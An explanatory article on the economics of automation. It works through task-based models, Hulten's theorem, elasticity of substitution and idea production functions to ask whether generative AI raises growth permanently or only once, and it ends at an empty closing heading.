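# Automating cognitive work and automating routine tasks: diminishing returns and the case that generative AI is different

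## The claim and the terms it uses

Automation means using machines or software to do work that people did before. It has gone on for centuries, from the threshing machine to the payroll program, and few economists doubt that it has made countries richer. They disagree about how long the gains from each round last. Generative AI, which learns from examples to produce text, code, images or other content and now also works as an agent on long tasks, has sharpened that disagreement. Much of the disagreement is about the claim that automating routine physical or clerical work raises productivity once and the effect then fades, whereas automating reasoning and creative work may lastingly speed up growth. The reason given is that the people who do reasoning and creative work also come up with the ideas that later growth depends on.

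Economists have argued for both parts of the claim, though not always together. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, attributed lasting productivity growth to new ideas and concluded, "Automating what we have can only take us so far!" Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, expected generative AI to permanently raise the growth rate by speeding up innovation. One can accept that automating routine tasks has diminishing returns and still doubt that generative AI will be different.

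### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually ask which tasks a machine can do, rather than whether it can do a whole job. A task is a unit of work needed to produce something, and either a person or a machine may do it. A job is a bundle of tasks. For example, software that read X-rays perfectly would take over only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also consult with patients, coordinate with other physicians, manage staff and keep up with medical research, as Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, distinguish tasks from skills, which are the capabilities a worker brings to them.

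Products break down in the same way. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, introduces the approach with the example of a car, which a firm makes by designing it, procuring the parts, assembling them and welding them. Within one narrow task, Restrepo treats machine and worker as perfect substitutes, since the weld is the same whether a robot or a person makes it. But one task can't substitute for another in this way, because no amount of extra welding makes up for a missing design. Much of the argument about AI and growth comes from combining these two points.

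The usual way of sorting tasks goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that someone could write down, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them. They also separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, which people do mainly by thinking and communicating, and the two distinctions together give four groups.

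| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Sorting items, repetitive assembly | Cleaning a building, driving a truck |
| Cognitive | Keeping records, calculating, serving customers at a bank counter | Diagnosing an illness, writing a legal brief, managing people |

Both cognitive and manual work can therefore be routine or nonroutine. Bookkeeping is cognitive and routine, while cleaning a hotel room is manual and, by this definition, nonroutine. Machines had taken over a good deal of cognitive work decades before generative AI. When people contrast automating routine tasks with automating cognitive work, they usually have nonroutine cognitive work in mind, such as research, design, diagnosis and persuasion.

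Autor and colleagues predicted that computers would replace workers in both routine groups, make little difference to cleaning and driving, and make nonroutine cognitive workers more productive. They put the idea into a short formula:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of nonroutine work. Because C and L_R are added, a unit of computer capital does the same work as a unit of routine labor. Because the two terms are multiplied, each kind of work needs the other, and output is zero without nonroutine labor, however many computers the firm buys. US data from 1960 to 1998 fit the prediction fairly well. Routine work shrank and nonroutine cognitive work grew in industries that computerized quickly, and the pattern was weak in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The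 evidence is a correlation across industries, since an experiment on whole economies wasn't possible.

### Tasks that nobody could write rules for

Routine tasks were automated first because computers follow stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every case. Autor and colleagues trace this principle to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Once the price of computing had fallen more than a trillion-fold, it became profitable to automate almost any task whose steps a programmer could list. Nineteenth-century office technology had led firms to hire more clerks, but computers did the clerks' work. A machine did not have to do everything a person did. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

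The gap between what people can do and what they can explain held computers back. "We can know more than we can tell," the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, gives the examples of riding a bicycle, telling a joke and recognizing an adult's face in a baby photograph. A child can learn to ride by trial and error without knowing the physics of gyroscopes, but a programmer had to specify every step, branch and exception. For this reason, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) classified driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check as nonroutine. They noted in a footnote that engineers were working on software that recognized patterns, but that it had so far played little role.

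Learning software gets around Polanyi's problem because nobody has to state the rule. To make a program read handwritten digits, engineers show it many images labeled with the right answers. After each error, a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program, until its answers mostly match the labels. Whatever rule the program has learned is spread across those numbers. Language models learn in much the same way from text, by predicting what comes next. Autor and Thompson regard this ability to learn as what is new about AI. Every automating machine has taken over something that only people used to do, and pocket calculators were already better than people at arithmetic, but before AI the main tools that could learn from experience were work animals.

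By late 2026 learning software could do much nonroutine cognitive work, but not all of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their own research institute, Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended judgment. The institute had already dropped a basic charting task from the test because one model usually did it acceptably on the first try. Scores are lower on harder material. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark from eleven demanding fields, such as chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%.

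Progress has still been quick. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

### Levels and growth rates

Whether any of this changes growth depends on what one measures. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the economy gets more out of the same workers and equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) captures the latter: it is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the standard accounting is:

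growth of labor productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

Suppose capital earns a third of income and capital per hour worked grows by 3% a year. The extra capital then adds one percentage point to labor productivity growth. If labor productivity grows by 2% a year, TFP growth accounts for the other point.

Automation can raise output much more than TFP, because part of the output gain comes from using more capital. Restrepo estimates that computer-driven automation between 1980 and 2016 raised US output by about 20% but TFP by only about 4%, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year. The TFP estimate assumes that machines cut the cost of each task they took over by 30%, and it would rise or fall with that assumed saving.

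A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. For example, if an economy produces 100 today and would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a new technology that adds 10% to output once has a level effect, while one that adds nothing at first but raises growth from 2% to 2.5% has a growth effect.

| | No new technology | One-time 10% gain | Growth of 2.5% |
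|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 122 | 134 | 128 |
| After 50 years | 269 | 296 | 344 |

After ten years, the one-time gain looks much better. The faster-growing economy overtakes the one with the one-time gain in the twentieth year, and after fifty years it is 28% larger than it would have been without the technology. The economy with the one-time gain stays permanently 10% larger.

The example also explains why early data are weak evidence about long-run growth. Firms adopt a technology at different times. If the 10% gain arrives evenly over ten years, annual growth is almost 3% for that decade, faster than in the economy with the permanent improvement, and then falls back to 2%. An economist in year eight would see a boom but could not tell from the growth figures alone whether it would last.

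### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People who say that automation has diminishing returns may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that each further improvement to the same task is worth less. The formula of Autor, Levy and Murnane shows how this happens. Suppose β is one half, nonroutine labor is fixed, and there is initially one unit of routine work, done by people or computers. A second unit raises output by 41%, a third by 22% and a fourth by 15%, because the same few designers and managers have to make use of it all. Every doubling of routine work still adds 41%, however. For the gain from a doubling to shrink as well, tasks must be harder to substitute for one another than this formula allows. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make that assumption in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. An essential task that improves slowly then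 becomes a weak link, which limits total output however much the other tasks improve.

A different idea is that each additional *task* is worth less to automate. The gain from automating a task depends on how much firms spend on it and how much the machine saves. If a task makes up 5% of costs and a machine does it 30% more cheaply, total costs fall by 1.5%. If the machine is only 4% cheaper, they fall by 0.2%. If firms automate the tasks with the biggest savings first, later tasks will save less. Restrepo describes "so-so" technologies that displace workers while saving little.

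The US record does not support this as a general rule. Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if the set of tasks done by machines had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. By their calculation, 87% of the private business sector's TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the growth came from moving machines on to new tasks rather than improving them on old ones. The exact figure deserves some caution because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

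Finally, the phrase may mean that the boost to growth fades once everyone has adopted the technology. This is the level effect, and it can occur even with an excellent technology, because a firm can switch to it only once. In one projection by Baily and colleagues, generative AI adds 18% to productivity over ten years, and growth then returns to its earlier 1.5%. To keep growth up, firms need either a continuing supply of tasks to automate or a faster flow of new ideas.

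The claim about reasoning and creative work is mainly that the boost need not end once the technology has been adopted. The claim allows for diminishing returns within any one task. Further improvements in how well a model drafts contracts may eventually be worth almost nothing, and the claim could still be true if similar models made laboratories permanently more productive.

### Three answers to the claim

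Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek think generative AI differs from earlier waves of automation, which mostly changed physical jobs and routine cognitive tasks. Generative AI changes creative and unstructured work, and so, they argue, it speeds up innovation as well as production.

Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest form of automation, which is a very old process. They expect growth to speed up only slowly as long as people still do some of the essential tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

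Other critics object to the terms themselves. Many jobs, and some single tasks, mix rule-following with judgment, and software that learns keeps shifting the boundary between the two. If that boundary isn't stable, "routine" and "cognitive" automation may not be distinct kinds of automation with different futures.

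## Why automating the same tasks further brings smaller and smaller gains

The economist Charles Hulten turned the link between spending on a task and the gain from improving it into a theorem in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small productivity improvement in one industry raises TFP by the improvement multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For a single task the weight is its cost share, the fraction of total spending on production that goes to it:

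rise in output = cost share of the task × improvement in the task

If firms spend 5% of their costs on a task and get 10% better at it, output rises by about 0.5%.

Suppose a car maker's welders get faster and it moves some of them to assembly. If the firm had already divided its workers sensibly, an extra hour was worth as much in assembly as in welding, so moving a few people changes almost nothing. The gain therefore depends only on the hours saved, not on how easily welders can switch jobs, and welding's share of costs reflects how many hours there were to save. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of the theorem to AI by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them.

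Hulten's theorem is only an approximation for large changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with the electricity industry. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that equal productivity losses would do equal damage. But a large loss of electricity would be much worse, because shoppers can go to another store, while most factories have no substitute for power. The theorem also implies that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23%, but Baqaee and Farhi get 0.61% once they allow for the rise in oil's share of spending as oil became scarce. Conversely, when industries depend on one another, the theorem overstates the benefit of a large improvement in one of them.

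### How easily one task makes up for another

Hulten's theorem leaves out the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.3 and a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 0.3% more of it relative to the rest, so its share of their costs falls. If σ is one, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price and the cost share stays the same. If σ is above one, the cost share rises.

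Jones and Tonetti use the standard formula with this property. For two groups of tasks, done in amounts Y₁ and Y₂, total output Y satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

where a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative (it is −7/3 when σ is 0.3), so each term gets *smaller* as the amount of that task grows. If Y₁ becomes infinite, its term shrinks to zero and the equation still gives a finite output, which depends on Y₂. The second group of tasks is then the weak link. The formula of Autor, Levy and Murnane, in which routine and nonroutine work multiply each other, is the case of σ equal to one. It has no such ceiling.

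Economists have not measured σ directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 and support the choice with studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labor. One meta-analysis finds an average of 0.3 across those estimates, and two recent papers give ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, firms can use less of the tasks that people do and can also give some of those tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses but σ covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits, which Restrepo's model also implies. All the estimates come from price changes that firms have faced, and those changes are much smaller than a task's cost falling to zero.

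The history of computers also points to a low σ. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become extremely cheap. If σ were above one, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The earlier rise is also consistent with a low σ if firms were then extending computers to new tasks faster than prices were falling.

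### When a group of tasks becomes free

Suppose the economy could do unlimited amounts of some tasks without using any labor or capital. Hulten's theorem doesn't work here because it multiplies a cost share by the size of the improvement, which is infinite. Jones and Tonetti get a finite answer from the formula with σ.

In a competitive economy, a group's cost share equals its term in the formula divided by the total. If the first group has cost share s, the second has

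1 − s = a₂ × (Y₂/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

When the first group becomes free, its term disappears. If the amount of the other tasks stays as it was, new output satisfies

(new Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

Dividing both sides by the old Y^((σ−1)/σ) makes the right-hand side equal to 1 − s. Solving for the ratio of new to old output gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In one example, Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of GDP, using an industry category that includes software publishers but not programmers who work for a bank, for instance. In another, on cognitive labor, they note that about two thirds of GDP goes to workers and assume that half of this pays for work that could be done remotely on a computer. This category includes bookkeeping as well as research, so it is broader than nonroutine cognitive work.

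| Gain in output if the tasks become free and other tasks stay as they were | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive labor (one third of costs) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti report 18% for cognitive labor at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19%. In a 2026 talk, Jones said that infinite software would make people "just 2% richer", which is the result for σ = 0.5. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of σ, the gain is less than half of that.

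The gain from automating cognitive labor depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.3, perfect, unlimited cognitive work would add about a fifth to output, as much as ten years of ordinary growth. If it is 0.75, output would more than triple. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives to disagreement over how much weak links limit output.

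### When the freed workers move

The 19% figure rests on the strong assumption that if cognitive work became free, the people and equipment that used to do it would stay idle. Over time, many would presumably move to tasks that machines still could not do.

Suppose all of them move, and that they are as productive in their new tasks as the people already there. The remaining tasks used to get a fraction 1 − s of the economy's labor and capital and now get all of it, which is 1/(1−s) times as much. The amount of those tasks rises by the same factor, so the earlier formula needs to be multiplied by it:

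new Y / old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1−s) = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

With s at one third and σ at 0.3, output rises by 78% instead of 19%. For software, the gain is 2.9% instead of 0.9%. Jones and Tonetti derive an expression of the same form for labor's productivity when a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer tasks.

Whether workers can move therefore matters about as much as σ does. Even if σ were practically zero, so that no amount of one task could make up for another, moving everyone to the remaining tasks would raise output by 50%, because those tasks would have 50% more workers and machines. If nobody moved, output would not rise. Such moves add almost nothing to output after a small improvement, which is why Hulten's theorem can leave them out, but after a very large one they can add more than the improvement does on its own.

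The truth probably lies between the two figures and moves from one toward the other over time, because an accountant can't become an electrician in a month, and some never will. The second formula also assumes that the freed machines are as useful as the freed people, but some office equipment is of no use on a building site. So 78% is better read as an upper estimate for σ = 0.3 and one third of costs than as a forecast.

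### Improving the same tasks again

Real technologies improve by steps. Suppose firms double their productivity at the same third of tasks, then double it again, while workers and capital move freely. If m is how many times more productive firms have become at those tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s + s × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

As m grows without limit, this becomes the formula in the last section, which gives a gain of 78%. For σ = 0.3, the gain approaches that limit as follows.

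| Productivity at the improved tasks | Total output | Gain from the latest doubling | Cost share of the improved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 33% |
| 2 | 121.6 | 21.6% | 24% |
| 4 | 139.3 | 14.5% | 16% |
| 8 | 152.4 | 9.4% | 10% |
| 16 | 161.6 | 6.0% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 178.5 | | 0% |

As the improved tasks get cheaper, firms don't want much more of them, so their cost share shrinks. If it had stayed at one third, each doubling would have added 26%. Hulten's theorem still holds for each small improvement, but the cost share it uses as a weight keeps falling. By the time firms are 16 times as productive at these tasks, they have nearly four fifths of all the gain the tasks can bring.

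In the theory, as in this example, returns diminish because the economy has less use for each further doubling. Each doubling is still as big as the one before, and engineers may be making progress as fast as ever.

### Baumol's cost disease

If the fast-improving tasks take a falling share of spending, the slow ones must take a rising share. William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. For example, a barber today may give only as many haircuts in a day as a barber did in 1960, while factory workers produce far more and earn more. Barbershops have to raise wages too, or their staff will leave for better-paid jobs. Because a haircut takes as long as ever, its price has to rise relative to that of a television. People still want haircuts, so they spend a larger part of their income on them.

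As spending shifts, an economy that gets steadily better at making televisions but no better at cutting hair will see its overall productivity growth move closer to that of hairdressing. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Their standard example of a sector that improves quickly is agriculture, where productivity has risen fast and the share of GDP has fallen toward zero.

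Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift took a total of 20 percentage points off US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014. That is about 0.3 points a year, a large amount when TFP grows by little more than 1% a year. They compared actual growth with what it would have been if each industry's share of sales had stayed constant, so the estimate includes any shift in spending toward slow-growing industries, whatever caused it. For example, people may want more health care and education as they get richer, even if relative prices don't change.

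### Automating more tasks

Firms can also automate tasks that people still do. Economists often call this broadening, and call further improvement of already automated tasks deepening. The two have very different effects. The next table shows output, relative to its starting level of 1, when tasks with different cost shares become free, again assuming that σ is 0.3.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if freed workers and capital stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
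|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 75% | 1.81 | 7.25 |
| 90% | 2.68 | 26.8 |
| 95% | 3.61 | 72.2 |
| 99% | 7.20 | 720 |

Each row shows the most that deepening can raise output through those tasks. Broadening means moving down the table, and each step raises output by more than the last. When workers can move between tasks, making the first 10% of tasks free raises output by 16%, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 2.7. The gains grow because the remaining tasks make up a larger share of costs. A task that starts at 1% of costs rises to 10% once tasks that made up 90% of costs are free, so by Hulten's rule an improvement in it is worth ten times as much.

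The bottom rows are somewhat doubtful. Real machines need electricity, buildings and repairs, and a data center uses resources that could have gone elsewhere. It is also hard to believe that everyone would be equally good at the last 1% of tasks. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these details, since the same effect appears in the column where nobody moves.

Jones illustrates weak links by saying that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects". With equal costs across the 20 links and σ at 0.3, output would rise to 2.3 times its old level if the freed workers all stayed idle, and to 15 times if they all moved to the remaining three links. Neither gain is modest by ordinary standards, so the remark is right only if σ is well below 0.3 and the freed workers find little else to do.

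Steadily automating new tasks can keep growth going for a long time. Suppose that each year machines take over, at almost no cost, 2% of the tasks that people still do. Labor then concentrates on a slightly smaller set of tasks every year, and with σ at 0.3 output grows by about 2.9% a year (2% divided by 0.7). Aghion and colleagues construct an economy of this kind, in which growth is steady and capital's share of income settles at around one third, even though people do a fraction of the tasks that shrinks toward zero. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, but the falling price of what machines already make offsets this.

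So each round of automation has a level effect, and a series of rounds can look like permanently faster growth until machines have taken over every task they can. If 5% of tasks always need a person, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building, output can't exceed the limit in the 95% row unless people get better at those tasks. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which they do. If machines can do everything, no weak link remains and the formulas no longer limit output. The results of Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend largely on which of these cases applies.

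### So-so technologies

The machines used for automation have been very good so far. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that workers have more to fear from "so-so technologies", which save little, than from "brilliant" ones.

Automation takes tasks away from workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also has a productivity effect: lower costs make products cheaper, so people can buy more and firms need more labor for the remaining tasks. If a supermarket spends 8% of its costs on cashiers and replaces them with self-checkout machines that are 50% cheaper, its total costs fall by 4%, and customers have noticeably more money to spend elsewhere. If the machines are only 5% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.4%. The cashiers lose the same work in both cases, but the second creates very little new demand for their labor.

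Restrepo measures the saving by comparing the cost of a task done by workers with its cost when done by a machine. The saving is large if the machine is very productive or if the workers' skills are scarce and therefore expensive. By this measure, a machine that replaces low-paid workers is more likely to be so-so than an equally capable machine that replaces specialists, and the same machine can be so-so in a low-wage country and well worth having in a high-wage one.

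We have reason to expect many new technologies to start out so-so. If machines improve gradually, a firm that watches its costs will switch as soon as the machine is as cheap as the worker, when switching saves nothing. Jones and Tonetti show that when automation proceeds smoothly like this, the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at a task once done by a person whose productivity stayed the same.

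A so-so technology that barely pays for itself today could lead to a large gain, or it could stay where it is for decades. Economists can't tell which from the early savings. The outcome depends on how fast the machine improves after firms adopt it and, by the arithmetic of the earlier sections, on how large a share of costs the task still makes up by then.

### What the formulas imply for cognitive work

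The gain from making tasks free depends on their cost share, on σ, and on whether workers can move, but not on whether the tasks are routine. If firms spend 2% of their costs on bookkeeping and 2% on design, the formulas give the same gain when software takes over either one. Further improvement in either brings smaller and smaller gains. These diminishing returns come from improving some tasks while others stay the same, so generative AI would face them just as spreadsheets did.

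Automating cognitive work could still be worth more, even under this theory. Cognitive work makes up a much larger share of costs than software or any single kind of machine. Cognitive workers are often expensive, so the savings per task may be bigger. A technology that learns might also broaden automation to new tasks faster than one that needs a programmer to write down every rule. But these are differences of degree, and growth would slow once AI had automated every task it can do.

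The claim that reasoning and creative work is different depends on effects the formulas leave out, because they hold productivity at all other tasks constant. That is a reasonable simplification for most work, since better bookkeeping doesn't make welders more productive, but not for research. Research takes up only a few percent of GDP, so by the formulas free research would bring a gain of a few percent at most, roughly the same as free software. But research also produces things like better welding robots, new drugs and new crops, which raise productivity at tasks that no researcher performs.

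## The case that generative AI is different

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Baily and colleagues put numbers on the two gains they expected from generative AI: a one-time rise in output and a faster rate of invention. The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, but they make the argument easy to check.

### Two channels

Cognitive workers mostly produce things that people want now, such as contracts, diagnoses and insurance policies. Baily and colleagues suppose that generative AI makes these workers 30% more productive over a decade or two, and that cognitive work accounts for about 60% of the value the economy produces. By Hulten's theorem, output rises by the product of the two figures, or 18%. A 30% improvement is large enough for weak links to reduce the gain, but only to 16% if σ is 0.3 and workers are free to move. This production channel raises the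 level of output but not its long-run growth rate. The 60% includes bookkeepers as well as engineers, so the effect differs from that of earlier software only in size.

The same workers also invent things, which is the innovation channel. Baily and colleagues include both scientists and the managers who put new methods to use across the economy, and they think the managers may matter more. If productivity has been growing by 2% a year and the cognitive labor behind that growth becomes 20% more productive, growth rises to 2.4% and stays there "in perpetuity".

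Baily and colleagues estimate that the economy would be 5% larger after ten years. With compounding, the gap is actually 4%, because an economy that starts at 100 reaches 126.8 instead of 121.9, and it does not pass 5% until the thirteenth year. The error does not undermine the argument, but the corrected figures show how slowly the innovation channel works. Baily and colleagues call this channel "ultimately more important", but on their own numbers it would take 42 years to add as much as the 18% from the production channel.

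Their twenty-year projection looks more dramatic because it assumes that annual growth rises by a full percentage point from a baseline of 1.5%. Together with the 18% from the production channel, this raises productivity by 93% over twenty years, against 59% with the production channel alone. Adding a full point would require innovation to run two thirds faster. In the worked example it runs one fifth faster, which would raise productivity by 69% over the same period.

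### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by what happens to productivity growth once everyone has them. The light bulb raised only the level of productivity, and growth fell back once homes and factories had switched to it.

The dynamo, an electric generator, represents general-purpose technologies. According to *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the concept in 1995 to describe technologies that spread through the whole economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Better generators made new electrical machines worth building, and each new machine gave people a reason to improve the generators. Any single improvement raises productivity once without permanently raising its growth rate, so a general-purpose technology sustains higher growth only as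 long as its core keeps improving.

The microscope represents inventions in the method of invention, which make research more productive. Microscopes add almost nothing to output directly, but they let biologists find things they would otherwise miss. If such a tool made research permanently faster, it might raise growth for good, even if the tool itself never improved.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026, revised version), Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI belongs with both the dynamo and the microscope. Estimates of how far AI has spread depend on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of firms used some form of AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025 from a survey dominated by large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13% used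 it every day.

The case for continuing improvement is stronger. Until 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15 trillion, so the price of a calculation fell by about 98%. Further inventions have followed, including coding assistants and agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims.

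To support the comparison with the microscope, Baily, Byrne and colleagues describe what generative AI can do in research. It can fill in the missing parts of a blurred telescope image, extract data from large collections of text, and simulate a factory or a patient so that researchers need fewer physical trials. Their numbers mostly show that researchers use AI, not that they discover more with it. Scientists account for a much larger share of the questions people ask the AI model Claude than of employment. About 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023. US patents related to AI rose by about 50%, but they reached that level in 2019, before ChatGPT, and they measure research *on* AI more than research *with* it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" and leave open whether drafting with AI saves researchers time after they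 check the drafts.

They also point out that recent productivity growth already includes gains from computers and earlier machine learning, and that those gains may be running out. If so, generative AI has to replace them before growth can rise. Even if it is both a dynamo and a microscope, productivity might grow no faster than before.

### What "in perpetuity" requires

Whether faster research means permanently faster growth depends on how new ideas come from old ones. Economists describe this with an idea production function:

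new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The stock of ideas is whatever makes labor and equipment more productive, so economists measure it by productivity. Research effort includes the work of people and machines. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for others. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries help, as calculus helped physics. If φ is negative, new ideas become harder to find as the stock grows, because people found the easy ones first. If φ is zero, the same effort yields the same number of new ideas regardless of how many already exist.

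Dividing both sides by the existing stock gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = constant × (research effort)^λ / (existing ideas)^(1−φ)

When φ equals one, the denominator is always one, so growth does not depend on the stock of ideas. If λ also equals one, 20% more research effort makes growth 20% faster permanently, as Baily and colleagues describe. When φ is below one, every new idea makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve, so growth jumps at first and then falls back.

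If φ were 1, growth should have sped up over the past century as research workforces in rich countries grew enormously, but it hasn't. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that λ/(1−φ) is about one third for the US economy. This ratio, r, is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The values λ = 1 and φ = −2, for example, fit this estimate. A one-time 20% rise in research effort would then make the stock of ideas 1.2^(1/3) times as large in the long run, a gain of about 6%.

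The table compares the two cases. Both economies would have grown by 2% a year without AI. With φ at −2, keeping up that growth requires research effort to grow by 6% a year even without AI, and AI adds its 20% to that.

| Years after research effort rises by 20% | Growth rate if φ = 1 | Extra output if φ = 1 | Growth rate if φ = −2 | Extra output if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
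| 10 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 8% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 22% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Long run | 2.4% | no limit | 2.0% | 6% |

The value of φ makes little difference in the first decade, so the example of Baily and colleagues is a fair guide to the 2030s under either assumption. Their claim that the effect continues "in perpetuity" holds only under the assumption that most of the evidence contradicts.

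Some economists instead explain the long record of steady growth with models in which research can't speed up much beyond a certain point however many people work on it, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the last. More effort then raises growth only up to a ceiling, and rich countries may already be close to it. This explanation doesn't support the claim either, because a one-time improvement in research would do little for growth.

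### Is the limit in the researchers or in the ideas?

Estimates of φ come from research done by people, whose limits may be part of why ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues consider two reasons for this trend. One is the burden of knowledge. A young physicist must now learn far more than one in 1900 to reach the frontier, and then covers a narrower field. An AI system that has absorbed a much larger share of the literature might not have this problem. The other reason is that researchers may find the easy ideas first, as if fishing out a pond. AI might fish better, but it "would not change what is in the pond".

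If the burden of knowledge explains most of the slowdown, φ could rise as machines take over research, and the table's pessimistic column would be too pessimistic. Machines also have an advantage because many inventions combine existing ideas, and a person can keep only a few in mind at once. Nobody has measured how much of the slowdown each reason explains, and doing so would require evidence from fields where machines already do most of the research.

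### Automating research a little at a time

Growth can also stay higher if the improvement in research doesn't stop. Aghion and colleagues apply their model of steady automation to research as well as production. If machines take over some research tasks and then no more, ideas get only a level effect as long as φ is below one. If machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* research tasks every year, each researcher gets steadily more done:

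growth of ideas = (growth in the number of researchers + growth in work done per researcher) / (1−φ)

Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining research tasks each year, the same pace that gave 2.9% growth when applied to production tasks. With σ again at 0.3, work done per researcher also grows by 2.9% a year. With φ at −2, this raises long-run growth by about one percentage point, from 2% to 3%, with no more researchers than before. Automating research therefore adds about a third as much growth as automating production, although research accounts for only a few percent of the economy's work. This is the best reason to think that automating research matters more than automating an equal amount of any other work.

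The result is sensitive to σ in research. If σ there equals one, so that research tasks substitute for one another more easily, even a one-time round of automation raises growth permanently. This is because machines then contribute more to research, new ideas raise output, and firms can build more machines as output grows. With σ below one, the extra growth ends if some research tasks are never automated.

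Faster invention can also weaken the incentive to invent. A firm pays for research because a new product earns profits until a better one replaces it. If AI makes replacements arrive almost at once, the product earns little. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which research has two stages and machines speed up only one. Growth falls because firms no longer find it worthwhile to pay people for the other stage.

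### Labor that firms can copy

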